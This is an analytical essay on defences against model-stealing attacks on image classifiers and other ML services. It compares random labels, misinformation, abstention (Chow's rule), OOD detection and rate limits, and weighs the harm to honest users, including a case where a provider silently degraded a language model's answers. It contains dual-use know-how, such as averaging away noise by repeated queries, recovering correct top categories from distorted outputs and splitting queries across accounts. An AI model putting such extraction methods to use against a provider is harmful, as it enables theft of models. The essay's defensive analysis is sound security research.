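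D-ADD does further damage by using account histories. The thief who mixed 5,000 genuine CIFAR-10 pictures into his queries, about one in ten, got a copy that reached only 27.5% accuracy, whereas Rolnick and colleagues reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one. Some of the difference arises because they had more correct labels. But D-ADD also mislabels genuine pictures that arrive in a suspicious window, so the thief probably received real answers for far fewer than 5,000 pictures and wrong labels for many of the others. Mislabelled genuine pictures were the most harmful kind in Rolnick and colleagues' comparison.

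Randomizing answers only for selected inputs doesn't always protect a model, however. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that answers each query with a linear model picked at random from a family of similar ones. The models agree on clear cases and differ on inputs near the boundary between the two categories, so only the borderline answers are unreliable. Attacks that concentrated on borderline inputs failed because about half the answers there were wrong. A simpler method that learned from randomly chosen inputs succeeded, using at most 10,000 queries for a rough copy and about 10 million for a very accurate one.

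A linear model uses the same few weights for every input, so a thief can work out its decision boundary from enough real answers about clear cases. Neural networks are more flexible, so real answers about one kind of picture reveal less about another. Giving random answers to the inputs a detector flags can therefore hide more about a neural network than about a linear model, as long as the flagged inputs are the ones that matter to the thief.

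### Fresh and fixed random labels

A service can draw a new label each time it receives a flagged picture, or give every repeat the same one.

If a service draws fresh noise for each query, someone can often filter it out by repeating the query and taking the most frequent answer. With ten categories and $t = 0.8$ on every query, that answer is the real label about 95% of the time after 50 repeats of a picture, and more than 99% of the time after 100. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove more generally that, with two categories, repetition overcomes fresh noise with a limited number of extra queries if the service answers every input correctly more than half the time. They add that with many categories the real label can still be the most frequent answer even if most answers are wrong, provided that the wrong ones are spread evenly.

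A thief who submits the same picture repeatedly can recover its real label only if some of the answers are real. If the detector flags a picture of a kitchen every time, the answers average out to an even spread over all the categories. The changing labels still reveal that the picture was flagged, which a fixed label would hide. The provider has to tie a fixed label to the picture's general features rather than to the exact file, or nearly identical pictures will get independently drawn labels.

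Fixed labels hinder a thief less if he has many pictures of the same kind. If he sends 1,000 different tulips and each has an 80% chance of a fixed random label, about 280 come back as "tulip" and about 80 as each of the other nine names. His copy can learn from these answers as easily as from repeats. In a very similar test, Rolnick and colleagues started with 2,500 correctly labelled digits and added random labels, either to the same digits or to new ones. The two methods gave essentially identical results.

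A fixed label also gives less protection under D-ADD, because the same picture can fail in one window and pass in another. Someone who sends it twice might then get both its fixed random label and its real one.

A copy can memorise fixed wrong labels, and a system called DAWN uses this to identify stolen models. DAWN returns wrong labels for a small share of each user's inputs and records which inputs those were. If a suspicious model reproduces the wrong labels, the owner has evidence of copying. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports that one copy of a CIFAR-10 model reproduced 92% of the wrong labels and still classified 79% of ordinary test pictures correctly. A copy of a digit-recognition model reproduced 98% of its wrong labels and was 96% accurate.

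*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison, reports that copies of a CIFAR-10 model under DAWN were up to 85.91% accurate, while the service itself scored 90.74%. DAWN plants labels to provide evidence later, and a small number of them does little to reduce the copy's accuracy.

### Random labels and systematic errors

Unlike random labelling, misinformation can produce some wrong labels more often than others. The table shows the answers a thief receives for one kind of input in a ten-category service. Each cell gives the share of answers with the real label, then the share with the most common wrong label.

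| Share of answers replaced, $t$ | Even random draw | Wrong label, spread evenly over the other nine | Always the same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% / 4% | 60% / 4.4% | 60% / 40% |
| 80% | 28% / 8% | 20% / 8.9% | 20% / 80% |
| 95% | 14.5% / 9.5% | 5% / 10.6% | 5% / 95% |
| 100% | 10% / 10% | 0% / 11.1% | 0% / 100% |

If the wrong label is always the same, it becomes more common than the correct one once the service replaces more than half of the answers. More queries then make the copy more certain of the wrong category. Priebe and colleagues simulated this by always using the next category in the list as the wrong label, and the limit on wrong labels fell from 90% to 50%. Rolnick and colleagues also tried making some wrong digits more likely than others, and accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label appeared almost as often as the correct one.

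Misinformation is therefore a stronger defence than a random draw when a detector catches most, but not all, of each kind of query. In the bottom row of the table, the random draw is stronger. If a service always called tulips "crocus" and crocuses "daffodil", a copy could learn to sort flowers perfectly under the wrong names, and the thief would need only one known example of each species to correct them. Labels that depend on the real category in a regular way still carry information about it, unlike an even random draw. It is hard to say how regular Adaptive Misinformation's errors are, since nothing makes its second network favour a particular wrong category.

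*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares eight defences and shows how much useful information can remain in answers that seem to ruin a copy. The paper's own defence, also called QUEEN, detects accounts whose queries cover too much of the central region of a training category. It then returns probabilities calculated to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. The table gives the accuracy of KnockoffNets copies of a CIFAR-10 model after 50,000 queries.

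| Defence | Copy trained on the answers as they came | Copy trained on the top category only | Best of seven attacks | Service's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.42% | 83.78% | 87.42% | 92.74% |
| Random noise added to the probabilities | 66.15% | 83.78% | 86.43% | 92.74% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 83.17% | 82.11% | 86.93% | 90.15% |
| QUEEN | 10.00% | 81.17% | 84.24% | 90.01% |

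Under the QUEEN defence, a copy trained in the ordinary way did no better than guessing. Averaging the answers to several altered versions of each picture didn't help the attacker, because the distortions all pushed in the same direction. But a copy trained on only the top category from each answer reached 81.17% accuracy, 2.6 points below the same attack on an undefended service. Most of the top categories must still have been right, with the distortion affecting the probabilities below them. The most successful attacks tried to reconstruct the original probabilities, and one of them produced a copy that was at least 84% accurate under every defence in the comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their protection is limited when an attacker can recover the correct top category.

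Adaptive Misinformation did badly here because its detector was lenient. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to 0.3 to limit the loss of accuracy for honest users, so most of the thief's pictures probably passed. It did better against a thief who sent altered versions of a small set of pictures and used only the top category. His copy reached 55.77% accuracy, compared with 63.51% on an undefended service and 61.45% under QUEEN. The service was returning wrong category names in that case, so discarding the probabilities didn't remove the damage.

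A copy that scores no better than guessing is thus weak evidence that the answers contain no information, unless copies trained on hard labels also fail. D-ADD was not among the eight defences, but it passes this stricter test, since a copy trained on its hard labels scored 10.2%.

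## Is a random answer ever better than declining to answer?

For the person who asked, a random answer is better than no answer only if getting no answer is nearly as bad for them as a mistake. Even then, the model's best guess is usually better than a random answer. The case for random answers therefore depends on the damage they do to someone copying the model.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a classifier should decline comes from Chow, a researcher in pattern recognition. He derived it in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), and in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) he analysed how a system's error rate depends on how often it declines. Suppose that a wrong answer costs the user $c_w$ and an abstention costs $c_r$. If the model gives its top category the probability $p_{\max}$, answering has an expected cost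 of $c_w(1-p_{\max})$, and the service should answer when

$$c_w(1-p_{\max})<c_r,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p_{\max}>1-\frac{c_r}{c_w}$$

If an error is ten times as bad as declining to answer, the service should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories, where declining is a fifth as bad as an error. The service should then answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" if it is below 20%, and decline in between.

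*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) applies the same idea to CIFAR-10 images, with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering breaks even at 80% confidence. The network predicted the reward for each choice instead of the category. As the images became less like the training data, its predictions drifted towards a constant, and it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier's predictions drift instead towards the frequency of each category in the training data, so it never abstains.

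The downside of abstaining depends on what happens next. *Learning with Rejection* gives the examples of further medical tests and transferring a caller to a customer representative. A provider who can't quantify this downside could instead set a maximum error rate or a minimum share of inputs to answer. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that these approaches all lead to the same kind of rule: answer when the expected loss from an error is below a threshold.

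*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each category can do better. OOD inputs are a likely source of such errors, for example when a classifier confidently labels an airplane as a cat or a dog.

### The best guess is at least as good as a random label

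Suppose the model is calibrated, so that when its top probability is 60%, for instance, its best guess is right 60% of the time. The probabilities of the $K$ categories add up to one, so the largest is at least $1/K$. A label drawn uniformly at random is right $1/K$ of the time. The model's best guess is therefore at least as likely to be right as a random label, and the two are equally likely to be right only if the model assigns every category the same probability.

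The argument also works when some errors are worse than others. The expected loss of a random label is the average of the expected losses of all the labels, and the lowest of these can't be above the average.

Declining has its own cost, so it can be worse than giving the model's answer. With ten categories, suppose a wrong answer costs the user $c_w=10$ and declining costs $c_r=1$. For a flagged in-distribution input, a random label then costs 9 on average. If the model would be right 70% of the time on such inputs, its own answers would cost 3 on average, so declining is the best response. If it would be right 94% of the time, its answers would cost only 0.6 on average, so the service should give them.

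A random label beats an abstention only if $c_r$, the penalty for abstaining, is greater than $c_w(1-1/K)$, where $c_w$ is the penalty for an error and $K$ is the number of categories. With ten categories, the penalty for abstaining must be more than 90% of the penalty for an error. With two categories, the limit is 50%. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) describes results in which the option to abstain lets a classifier learn faster from its data, even when the penalty for abstaining is just under that 50% limit.

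The best guess is at least as good as a random label, except when someone has altered the picture to fool the model. Someone can slightly alter a photograph of a tulip to make the model confident that it shows a crocus. The model isn't calibrated on such pictures and might get all of them wrong, whereas a random label would be right one time in ten. If it did, a random label would lower the expected cost in the example from 10 to 9, but declining would lower it to 1, so the service still has no reason to prefer a random label.

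If an input belongs to an unknown category, every label is wrong. The best guess and the random label then both incur the error penalty $c_w$, and declining is better whenever its penalty is smaller than $c_w$.

### Chow's rule with OOD inputs

Chow's rule in its original form assumes that every input is in-distribution. To extend it, let $\pi$ be the OOD share of all queries, and let $g(x)$ be the ratio of how common an input like $x$ is among OOD inputs to how common it is among in-distribution ones. If all OOD inputs belong to unknown categories, comparing the expected costs shows that the service should abstain when

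$$c_w(1-p_{\max})+(c_w-c_r)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)>c_r$$

Suppose the model assigns "tulip" a probability of 95% and 1% of queries are OOD. With the same costs as before, the service should decline if the picture is more than 5.5 times as typical of OOD inputs as of in-distribution ones. If 20% of queries are OOD, that threshold falls to 0.22.

Researchers call this problem selective classification with OOD detection. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) and *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) define the costs slightly differently but derive rules of the same form, with one term for the expected error and another for $g(x)$.

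Narasimhan and colleagues also proved that declining only when the highest probability falls below a threshold can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. The classifier divides its probability among the categories it was trained on, however likely it is that none of them is right. Suppose a picture has a 90% chance of showing a species that isn't on the list, a 9% chance of showing a tulip and a 1% chance of showing a crocus. A classifier trained only on the listed species will correctly give "tulip" a 90% probability among those species, so a service that relies on that figure will answer when it should decline.

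However, nobody knows $g(x)$. Franc and colleagues proved that no method can reliably learn the best rule from in-distribution data alone without assuming something about the OOD inputs. Their method, POSCOD, also uses an unlabelled mixture of in-distribution and OOD inputs, which a deployed service could record. They tested it on ImageNet with a score, where lower is better, that gives equal weight to the error rate on accepted in-distribution pictures and the share of OOD pictures accepted. Averaged over all settings, POSCOD scored between 4.2% and 7.4%, depending on the OOD collection, while a threshold on the highest probability scored between 9.4% and 17.5%. The improvement is large, but POSCOD had learned from other pictures in the same OOD collections.

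The improvement is much smaller for detectors that don't learn from such samples. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues used one threshold for the highest probability and another for a separate OOD score. On CIFAR-100, adding the OOD score raised their combined measure of success from 67.4 to at most 67.7 for near OOD pictures, and from 57.0 to at most 59.2 for far ones. A pair of thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data also transferred imperfectly to handwritten digits, scoring 26.0 when the best possible pair would have scored 31.9. For a provider that doesn't know what its OOD inputs will look like, the simple form of Chow's rule may be almost as good as anything more elaborate, at least for near OOD inputs.

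A separate detector can still help when the classifier's probabilities don't reveal that an input has changed. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tests a classifier for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5% when the test data included recordings with an altered sampling rate. A threshold on the classifier's highest probability improved accuracy on ordinary recordings but did not protect effectively against the altered ones. The OOD detector raised accuracy on the mixed data to 80.7%, and combining the two methods gave the highest accuracy.

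But a better OOD detector doesn't always lead to better decisions about when to decline. *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025) studies a model that identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Networks trained to recognise the scanner type were better at detecting OOD images, particularly when the image characteristics had changed. Yet the main model's decisions about when to abstain were better with uncertainty estimates from networks trained on its own task. An image from an unfamiliar scanner is easy to detect, but the model may still classify it correctly.

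That distinction matters most for honest but unusual users whose inputs belong to known categories. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that the few earlier studies of abstention under changing data focused on new categories. It develops rules for abstaining when the inputs change but the categories stay the same.

### What the extra protection has to be worth

A random label and an abstention both withhold the model's answer from someone trying to steal the model, but only the random label also hides the fact that the query was flagged and corrupts the thief's training data. A provider has to decide whether this extra protection justifies the harm to honest users.

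Let $m$ be the attackers' share of flagged queries, and $v$ the value of the extra protection per flagged attack query, compared with abstaining. Suppose for now that all other flagged queries are in-distribution. Each of these costs its sender $c_w(1-1/K)$ with a random label and $c_r$ with an abstention. The random label is better overall if

$$m\,v>(1-m)\left[c_w\left(1-\frac1K\right)-c_r\right]$$

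In the million-query example with 1% OOD queries, the detector flagged 49,500 in-distribution inputs and 8,000 OOD ones. If all 8,000 were attacks, $m$ is about 13.9%. With $c_w=10$, $c_r=1$ and $K=10$, the bracket equals 8, and the extra protection has to be worth more than

$$v>\frac{49{,}500}{8{,}000}\times 8=49.5$$

abstention costs per attack query.

Honest unusual users raise this figure. Let $u$ be their share of flagged queries and $h$ the share that is in-distribution, so that $m+h+u=1$. If their inputs belong to unknown categories, no label can be right, and the condition becomes

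$$m\,v>h\left[c_w\left(1-\frac1K\right)-c_r\right]+u\,(c_w-c_r)$$

If attackers sent half of the 8,000 flagged OOD queries, the extra protection has to be worth more than 108 abstention costs. This is more than double the figure if they sent all 8,000, because there are half as many attack queries and slightly more harm to honest users. If the honest users' inputs belong to known categories, the figure is 107.

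The table shows how other changes to the example affect the result. Except in the second row, all OOD queries are attacks.

| Change to the example | Extra protection needed per attack query, in abstention costs |
|---|---|
| None | 49.5 |
| Honest users send half of the OOD queries (unknown categories) | 108 |
| 20% of all queries are OOD | 2 |
| The false positive rate is 0.5% instead of 5% | 5 |
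| A wrong answer costs only twice as much as an abstention | 5 |
| The provider uses the strict threshold (15% false positives, 95% of OOD inputs caught) | 125 |

Suppose an abstention costs an honest user one cent in lost time. Choosing random labels over abstentions then costs the 49,500 wrongly flagged users $3,960 in total, while the million queries bring in only $500 at Google's 2016 minimum price. A provider might still accept this to protect a very valuable model, but the honest users would bear the loss.

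### How much protection a random label adds

The digit experiments show roughly how much random labels could add to the cost of stealing a model. If a service answered a random one in 51 queries and declined the rest, a thief would need about 30,600 queries, or $15, to collect the 600 real labels that were enough for a 91.9% accurate copy. If the service gave random labels instead of declining, he would need the 510,000 examples that Rolnick and colleagues used to reach 90%, which would cost $255, or about 17 times as much. The ratio is only approximate because the two experiments used different set-ups, and an extra $240 will deter only a thief who places little value on the model.

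If the detector is nearly perfect, random labels add very little protection beyond what declining provides. At the setting where D-ADD's detector let through about 15 of the thief's 50,000 queries, declining the rest would leave him with about 15 real labels for ten categories. He could hardly train a good copy on those, even knowing they were real.

Concealing the flag is probably the more important benefit. A thief who sees which pictures the service declines can train a filter on them and send only pictures that are likely to get an answer. If the filter raised the share of his queries that get real answers from 20% to 60%, he would collect three times as many real labels for the same money. A provider can limit what he learns by giving the same message every time it declines. He would still know that the service had declined, but not whether it suspected him or was just unsure of the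 answer.

In the test by Yang, Chen and colleagues, openly closing suspicious accounts had already limited the copy to 15.2% accuracy. Random labels might have lowered this more than the flattened answers did, but there was little room to go lower, because random guessing would have scored 10%.

### Other responses to a flagged query

A provider can also respond in other ways, because detecting suspicious queries and changing the answers are separate steps. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language model defences, evaluates the two steps separately for this reason. The table compares the main options.

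| Response | What a thief gets | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Random label | A useless label that looks real | The right answer, without being told |
| Abstention | The knowledge that the service declined | The answer, but with a chance to look elsewhere |
| Human review | A correct label, if the input belongs to a known category | Time, and some privacy |
| Simpler fallback model | The simpler model's answer | Some accuracy |
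| Coarser answer | A true but less detailed label | Detail |
| Rate limit | Real answers, more slowly | Speed, if the user sends many queries |
| Costlier queries | Real answers, at a higher price | Money, time or computing power |

**Human review** is the best option for many honest users, but if a reviewer needs 30 seconds per picture, the 57,500 flagged queries in the example would take about 480 hours. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* describes a version of the abstention problem in which the limit is how fast someone can process the declined inputs. Review also has a serious weakness against theft, because a thief who has photographs of dogs but doesn't know their breeds would receive expert labels, which may be better than the model's.

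**A simpler fallback model** gives honest users a reasonable answer, and its theft would harm the provider less than theft of the main model. In the example, if it is right on 60% of wrongly flagged inputs, its answers have an average cost of 4 to honest users, less than half the cost of random labels. But a thief can copy the same accuracy that makes it useful to honest users.

Coarser answers partly avoid this problem. The service could say that a flower belongs to the lily family without saying that it is a tulip. That answer is true and may be enough for a gardener, but a copy trained on such answers learns only the families. Hard labels and flattened probabilities also hide detail, but they still give the thief the top category.

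*Model Privacy* considers adding small distortions to every answer, without a detector. It shows that a provider who knows how the attacker trains his copy can sometimes protect the model with distortions that honest users hardly notice. The proofs concern numerical answers, where small errors do little harm. They also assume that honest users and attackers send the same kinds of query, so they are relevant to attackers whom no OOD detector could catch. The main limitation is that a provider rarely knows the attacker's method.

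Rate limits leave the answers unchanged. With a limit of 1,000 queries a month, one account would need more than four years to send 50,000, but fifty accounts could send that many in a month.

A system can **make querying harder** without charging money. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a "proof-of-work" scheme, in which the user's computer has to do extra calculations for each query, but the user still gets the real answer. An honest user whom the system wrongly suspects would wait longer, which is a much smaller loss than acting on a wrong label.

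Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, designed a penalty that grows gradually. Their system protects encoders, which are models that turn an input into a list of numbers for use in other programs. It tracks how much of the encoder's range of outputs each account has covered, on the grounds that an honest user with one task needs only a small part of it, while a thief wants most of it. The penalty rises with the covered share $E$ as

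$$\lambda\left[\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)^{E/\beta}-1\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is approximately the penalty at a chosen coverage $\beta$, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply it rises. With $\alpha=5$, $\beta=0.9$ and $\lambda=10^{-6}$, an account that has covered 90% of the range has a penalty of 5, and one that has covered 45% has a penalty of about 0.002. In their tests the penalty was random noise added to the output, but they suggest that it could also be money, computation, delay or reserved disk space. Unlike Adaptive Misinformation, the formula doesn't turn a good answer into a useless one at a single threshold. An honest user with unusually varied needs would still pay more, however.

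B4B also transforms the numbers differently for each account, for example by shuffling their order, to stop thieves from spreading queries over many accounts. A customer with one account can use the shuffled numbers just as well, but a thief with several has to work out how the numbers from different accounts correspond. A flower service couldn't do this because its customers need the real names.

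### Random answers that are nearly as good

Some services can give random answers that harm honest users less than declining to answer would. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) studies services that predict costs, such as travel times, and return the plan with the lowest total cost. A delivery company might ask for the quickest route, given the weather. The defence has no detector. It finds the best plan, adds neighbouring plans that would become the best if the predicted costs changed slightly, and picks one of them at random. It records the choice and returns it whenever the same set of plans comes up again, so repeating a query doesn't reveal the alternatives.

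Suppose that three routes take 30, 31 and 32 minutes. A route chosen at random takes the driver one minute longer, on average, than the quickest route. If she would need five minutes to plan a route herself, the random answer is better for her than no answer. The right-hand side of the condition for random responses is then negative, so random responses are better than abstentions even if they provide no extra protection. The quickest route would still be better for her, so giving her a random one is justified only if it provides some protection in return for the lost minute.

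The paper proves an upper limit on how much worse the returned plan can be, which depends on how far apart the possible plans are and on the size of the predicted costs. It also proves that, under certain conditions, a copy's expected error has a lower limit, which does not fall as the provider allows a wider choice of plans. The second proof covers only attackers who treat every returned plan as the best one. An attacker who knows about the defence could instead treat each plan as close to the best.

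## What do honest users experience?

How much a random label harms an honest user depends on whether she finds out in time that it is wrong. Suppose a woman whose dog eats plants has just moved house, and lily of the valley, which is poisonous to dogs, is growing by the back door. She doesn't know what it is, so she photographs it at dusk with a flash and sends the picture to the seventeen-species flower service. The model would have named the plant correctly, but the detector flags the photograph.

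### One photograph and three designs

If the service abstains, she reads that it couldn't identify the photograph. She knows she still has no answer, so she keeps the dog indoors and tries again in daylight or asks a neighbour. If she complains about the refusal, the provider learns of a false positive.

An open refusal can still annoy people. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes asking Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, a harmless debugging question. The system treated the question as a cybersecurity risk and passed it to a weaker model, which the commenter found jarring and even a little offensive. But the commenter knew what had happened, started a new conversation and got the answer there.

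Now suppose the flower service draws a new random label for each query and answers "snowdrop". The user would have recognized "sunflower" as wrong, but "snowdrop" looks plausible to someone who knows neither plant, and most people would have no reason to ask again. If she does send the same photograph again, she will probably get a different name. She can then report that the answers keep changing, but resending the photograph won't show her which name is right.

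With a fixed random label, the second answer is "snowdrop" again, so the sensible check of asking twice makes her more confident of a wrong answer. A new photograph may not help, because a well-designed fixed label depends on the picture's general features, and another shot from the same spot at dusk might also come back as "snowdrop". If a daylight picture gets the right name, she has two conflicting answers and can't tell which to believe. Anything she reports will look like an ordinary misidentification.

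### When nobody reads the answers

Suppose a chain of garden centres sends the service 10,000 photographs overnight to fill its catalogue. The detector wrongly flags 500, and the model would have named 350 of those correctly.

| The 500 flagged photographs | Abstention | Fresh random label | Fixed random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries left blank | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong names in the catalogue | 0 | about 471 | about 471 |
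| Names that change if the chain runs the batch again | 0 | about 471 | 0 |

The blanks are a nuisance, but software can find them and queue them for a person. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes an interface that supports this by returning a structured reason when the service blocks a request from a customer's program. The program can then retry or switch to another model.

The random names go straight into the catalogue. Each species receives about 29 of them, which distorts the totals, especially for rare species. If the photographs include only 20 fritillaries, one of which the detector flags, the catalogue will list about 48, even if the model names all the unflagged photographs correctly.

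### What experiments suggest

No published experiment seems to have tested how honest users respond to the random labels of a model-stealing defence. The evidence comes from studies of other kinds of AI error, so applying it here is extrapolation.

The closest evidence on what honest users experience is a small pilot by Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), *Dice in the Black Box*. They asked twelve people to write about recent events in their lives while a gauge moved on the screen. They told the participants that the gauge showed an algorithm's judgment of how positive or negative the writing was, but it moved at random, with a slight drift in one direction. The median participant rated it 5 out of 7 for accuracy, or "slightly accurate". Several tested it by typing cheerful or gloomy words and still believed in it. Others made excuses for wrong readings, such as "I did not give it enough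 to work with".

Four of the twelve were acquaintances who tried early versions, so the exact rating means little. Even so, people deferred to a random gauge of their moods, which is striking because they know their own moods better than anyone. A user can more easily disprove a flower name, though, by looking up a picture.

People don't always accept random advice. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust* describes a card game in which the suggestions came in random order, half "higher" and half "lower". Several players remarked that the suggestions seemed arbitrary. However, they saw many suggestions in a row, and someone trying to identify a single plant has less chance to notice randomness because they see only one label.

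Larger experiments show that people recognise some wrong advice but accept a lot of it. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, 131 participants accepted 86% of an AI system's correct advice and 45% of its incorrect advice. Their ability to tell the categories apart, on a scale where zero is guesswork, was 0.95 in the first session, and later 2.46 with correct advice and 0.28 with incorrect advice. If users of the ten-category service in the million-query example accepted wrong labels at the same rate, they would accept about 20,000 of the 44,550 wrong random labels it sends for in-distribution inputs. This estimate is very rough because tasks differ so much.

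*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* tested 410 people on general knowledge. When advice they attributed to a language model contradicted their answer, they switched 58% of the time. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only 62% of the time, so switching barely changed accuracy, which went from 62.7% to 63.1%.

Feedback makes a large difference to how often an assistant persuades users. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, and one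 that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% for the wrong assistant and 38% for the right one. The woman with the dog gets no feedback unless the dog falls ill.

One comparison in the same work resembles the situation of a flagged user, who receives a false answer from a service that is usually right. After four conversations in which the assistant was correct, 24 students discussed a question with it while it argued for the wrong answer. Their confidence moved towards that answer by an estimated 46 points. Among 21 students whose assistant had been right only half the time, the shift was 23 points. These groups are small, and Jones, Wong and colleagues found that conversation persuades much better than a bare statement of the answer, which is closer to what a flower service sends. Still, a good record probably makes a random label more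 believable.

Providers would probably make matters worse by adding a written justification to each label, judging by the title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

Users who catch the errors may come to distrust the service's correct answers too. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that incorrect advice often led to worse diagnoses and could lower clinicians' trust in the system. Experts were less likely to follow the bad advice. Earlier researchers named two opposite tendencies, "algorithm aversion" (trusting a computer less than one should) and "algorithm appreciation" (relying on it too much). A defended service could produce both tendencies in different customers.

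An honest statement of uncertainty might help users, but nobody seems to have compared its effect with that of a disguised random label. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) describes an experiment that researchers could adapt. Participants see an AI system's answer and its stated confidence, decide whether the answer is right, and bet up to ten cents on their decision before learning the result. Replacing a few answers with confident random ones would show how much money participants lose on them and how many rounds pass before they bet normally again.

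### What support staff and engineers see

In the million-query example, the model's own mistakes and the random labels happen to cause the same number of wrong answers on in-distribution inputs. If customers are equally likely to complain about either kind of error, half of the complaints about wrong labels concern answers that the service falsified on purpose, and no one can tell from a customer's message which kind it is about.

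A support worker would normally try to reproduce the fault. If she runs the photograph through a copy of the model without the detector, she will often get the right name and may conclude that the customer made a mistake. Under D-ADD, the photograph may also pass the detector when she sends it through the public service, because her account's recent queries differ from the customer's.

The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports that when users complained in 2024 that Claude had become less capable, an Anthropic employee said the company had found no widespread problem and asked them to report anything "specific or replicable". That request is reasonable for an ordinary fault, but random labels are harder to report. Users can't replicate the error if the label changes each time, and if the label stays the same, they can replicate it but it looks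 like a normal mistake.

The number of complaints is also a poor guide. According to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng analysed 1.2 million votes from a website where people compare two anonymous language models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, apparently because users had become harder to please. But some complaints are justified. *Revisiting "Intelligence Drift"*, a commentary, points out that data from Anthropic later confirmed real faults. When a provider sends random labels, the defence itself is a third possible explanation for complaints, but only staff who know about it can consider it.

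Random responses can also mislead the model's engineers. If they estimate accuracy from customers' corrections, they will measure 91% on in-distribution inputs for a model that is 94% accurate. If customers then buy new cameras and the detector flags more of their pictures, the measured accuracy will fall further, and the engineers may retrain a model that hasn't got worse. If they train the next version on stored answers, they will be training it on the random labels meant to degrade the thief's model.

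Customers who test the service before buying it also measure 91%, and they can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model. A hospital that opens an account and sends 500 scans from an unusual machine could measure a much lower score under a detector like D-ADD's, because the whole batch may look suspicious. The hospital might then reject a model that works well on its scans.

An internal log would fix most of the provider's difficulties. For each query, the service would need to record the model's real answer, the answer it sent, the detector's score, the threshold and the software version. Support staff could then look up the query behind a complaint, and engineers could calculate accuracy from the real answers and keep the random ones out of training. The provider could also check whether some groups get more false positives than others. It would have to restrict access to the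 log strictly, since the log contains the answers a thief wants.

The log doesn't help customers who never complain, and using it to help those who do is risky. If support staff confirm that the service falsified an answer, a thief can pose as a puzzled customer to learn which of his queries the detector flagged.

### Should providers tell their users?

Anthropic faced this question in June 2026 over a different kind of safeguard, when it released Fable 5 with a measure against people using the model to help build competing frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), the safeguard "will not be visible to the user". It would make the model less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, and Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

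This safeguard responded to a request's topic rather than its distance from the training data, and it gave weaker answers rather than random ones. But the user was in much the same position, because she would get a deliberately worse answer that looked normal. Anthropic also had measures against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Their purpose was the closest to preventing model stealing, and Anthropic chose to make those measures visible from the start.

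After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised within days and made the hidden safeguard visible too. Flagged requests now go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, or are refused with a reason. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, and making it robust enough to withstand that takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, so the company could release the model quickly and still have very few false positives.

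*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes a more technical case for silence. Some automated attacks send a query, see whether the system flags it, alter it and try again. An attacker who can see the flags learns after each attempt whether he is getting closer, while a slightly worse answer is hard to interpret. One commenter replied that a well-funded attacker would study the patterns and learn to recognise the degraded answers. Another doubted this, since someone who has never seen the normal answers has little to compare them with. The doubt seems justified for a random flower label, as long as the attacker can't check the labels himself.

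The main argument for notifying users is that they can't report false positives they can't see. With the visible safeguards, reports came quickly. An immunologist said publicly that standard cancer terminology had triggered them, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. A writer who asked "What is protein?" got the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question soon worked normally. A LessWrong commenter was checking the mathematics in a paper when the system downgraded them, and wrote that the weaker model's work was so good that only the notice revealed the switch.

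Telling users when their inputs are flagged can mean more false positives, at least at first, because a visible detector has to flag more inputs to withstand probing. Honest users may still be better off. In the earlier example, a random label harmed a user nine times as much as an abstention, so a provider could openly refuse up to nine times as many honest inputs as it would have answered randomly before the total harm was equal.

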